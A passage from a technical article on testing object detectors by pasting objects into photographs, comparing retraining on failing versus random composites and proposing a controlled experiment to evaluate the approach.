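The Kyushu researchers used a version of YOLO that also estimates how uncertain it is. For each well-detected object in a COCO photograph, they pasted other objects at five distances from it, making about 100 composites per distance. The failure rate is the share of these composites in which the detector lost the object or changed its class or box. They calculated this rate separately for each object, so it isn't comparable with MetaOD's 10.2%.

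They then made new training images from the photographs that had produced failures. They pasted one to five objects into each, either at places where an insertion had caused a failure or at random places. After retraining, they repeated the test. The failure rate before retraining was 14.2%.

| Objects pasted into each training image | Failure rate, at failure locations | Failure rate, at random locations |
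|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.3% | 13.6% |
| 2 | 12.5% | 13.1% |
| 3 | 10.3% | 14.1% |
| 4 | 10.5% | 15.0% |
| 5 | 11.4% | 16.5% |

Failure locations gave the better result in every row, although the two columns barely differ for one or two objects. With three objects, the failure rate fell by just over a quarter. This is the best available evidence that retraining on failing composites improves a detector more than retraining on unselected ones.

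The averages don't show that retraining raised the failure rate for between 26% and 40% of the tested objects, depending on the set-up. Wang and colleagues call this overfitting and tried to reduce it in animal photographs by pasting objects where several failures had occurred close together. Failures fell from 12.39 to 7.52 per 100 tests, but Wang and colleagues also report that the retraining repaired 3.31 failures and caused 1.84 new ones, which should have lowered the total by only 1.47.

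The second test apparently used the same photographs as the first, since the researchers counted how many earlier failures the retraining had fixed. They had also used some of these photographs as backgrounds for the retraining, so the detector may have memorised them. The study reports no accuracy on unedited images after retraining and gives only one result for each set-up.

#### Fewer violations without much more accuracy

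*Not Using the Car to See the Sidewalk* (2018) made the opposite edit, removing objects from COCO photographs, and measured both outcomes on separate test images. It tested a classifier, which lists the classes in an image without drawing boxes. The classifier should score "keyboard" higher when another object is removed than when the keyboard is removed, but it failed to do so in 34% of cases.

The researchers first added images with a randomly chosen object removed to the training. In a second version, they also made the requirement part of the training penalty:

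penalty = max(0, score without the keyboard − lowest score with the keyboard)

For one photograph, the original classifier gave "keyboard" a score of 4.67 with the keyboard removed and 1.99 with the keyboard present but the monitors removed. The penalty for this pair would be the difference, 2.68. It becomes zero once the classifier gives the image with the keyboard the higher score.

| Training | Violations | mAP, COCO | mAP, objects in unusual surroundings |
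|---|---|---|---|
| original images | 34% | 60 | 50 |
| edited images added | 32% | 61 | 54 |
| edited images and penalty | 25% | 60 | 52 |

The version that gained the most accuracy on real photographs (last column) hardly reduced the violations, while the version with the fewest violations gained less accuracy. A developer therefore can't infer one result from the other, or take MetaOD's higher mAP as a sign of fewer violations.

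A similar penalty could apply to a detector whenever the score of a correctly detected object falls after an insertion. This would train the detector on the insertion relation directly, rather than indirectly through composites.

### An experiment that would settle the question

The researchers should divide the photographs into a training group and a test group before making any composites. Frames from the same drive belong in the same group, because consecutive frames are nearly identical. The researchers should divide the cut-outs in a similar way, so that the same van doesn't appear in both training and test images. The detector should be reasonably accurate before retraining, which requires far more than 900 photographs.

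The researchers then run the insertion test on the training group, collect the failures and continue training in four ways. All four use the same number of steps, and all but the first add the same number of images.

| Images added to the original photographs | What this version controls for |
|---|---|
| none | longer training |
| unedited copies of the photographs behind the failing composites | repetition of difficult scenes |
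| unselected composites | pasted objects in general |
| failing composites | – |

Every inserted object gets a label, and each composite appears with several kinds of blending. If retraining on the composites the detector failed on works no better than retraining on the unedited copies, the inserted objects contributed nothing. Searching for failures was unnecessary if retraining on the unselected composites works at least as well.

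#### Measuring the result

All four detectors should be tested on the same new composites, made from the test group and kept whether or not any detector fails on them. Testing only on old failures would make almost any change to the detector look like an improvement. Suppose a detector fails on 100 of 1,000 composites before retraining and on 100 afterwards, but only 60 of these are the same composites. Its failure rate on the old failures has fallen from 100% to 60%, although it still fails on 10% of all composites.

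A retrained detector may also have fewer violations because it reports fewer objects. The researchers should therefore compare the share of correctly detected objects that each detector loses after a new object is pasted in, rather than the share of images that fail, and list spurious detections separately. Some of the test composites should be made with a method not used in training, such as rendered objects if the training used cut-outs. If violations fall only for cut-outs, the detector has probably learned to cope with pasted edges.

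The researchers should measure accuracy on unedited photographs separately, using a test group with enough examples of the rare classes. They should use a third group of photographs to decide when to stop training. Wang and Su describe a "sweet spot" near 8,000 steps, but a developer who chooses the stopping point by its score on the test images will overestimate the gain.

Each version needs several runs with different random seeds. Suppose mAP varies between otherwise identical runs with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. With one run per version, the standard error of the difference between two versions is 0.8 × √2 = 1.1 points, almost as large as MetaOD's gain of 1.2 points. With five runs each, the standard error falls to 0.8 × √(2/5) = 0.5 points. Training four versions five times each, at 10,000 steps per run, takes 200,000 steps, as many as Wang and Su used to train their detector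 originally.
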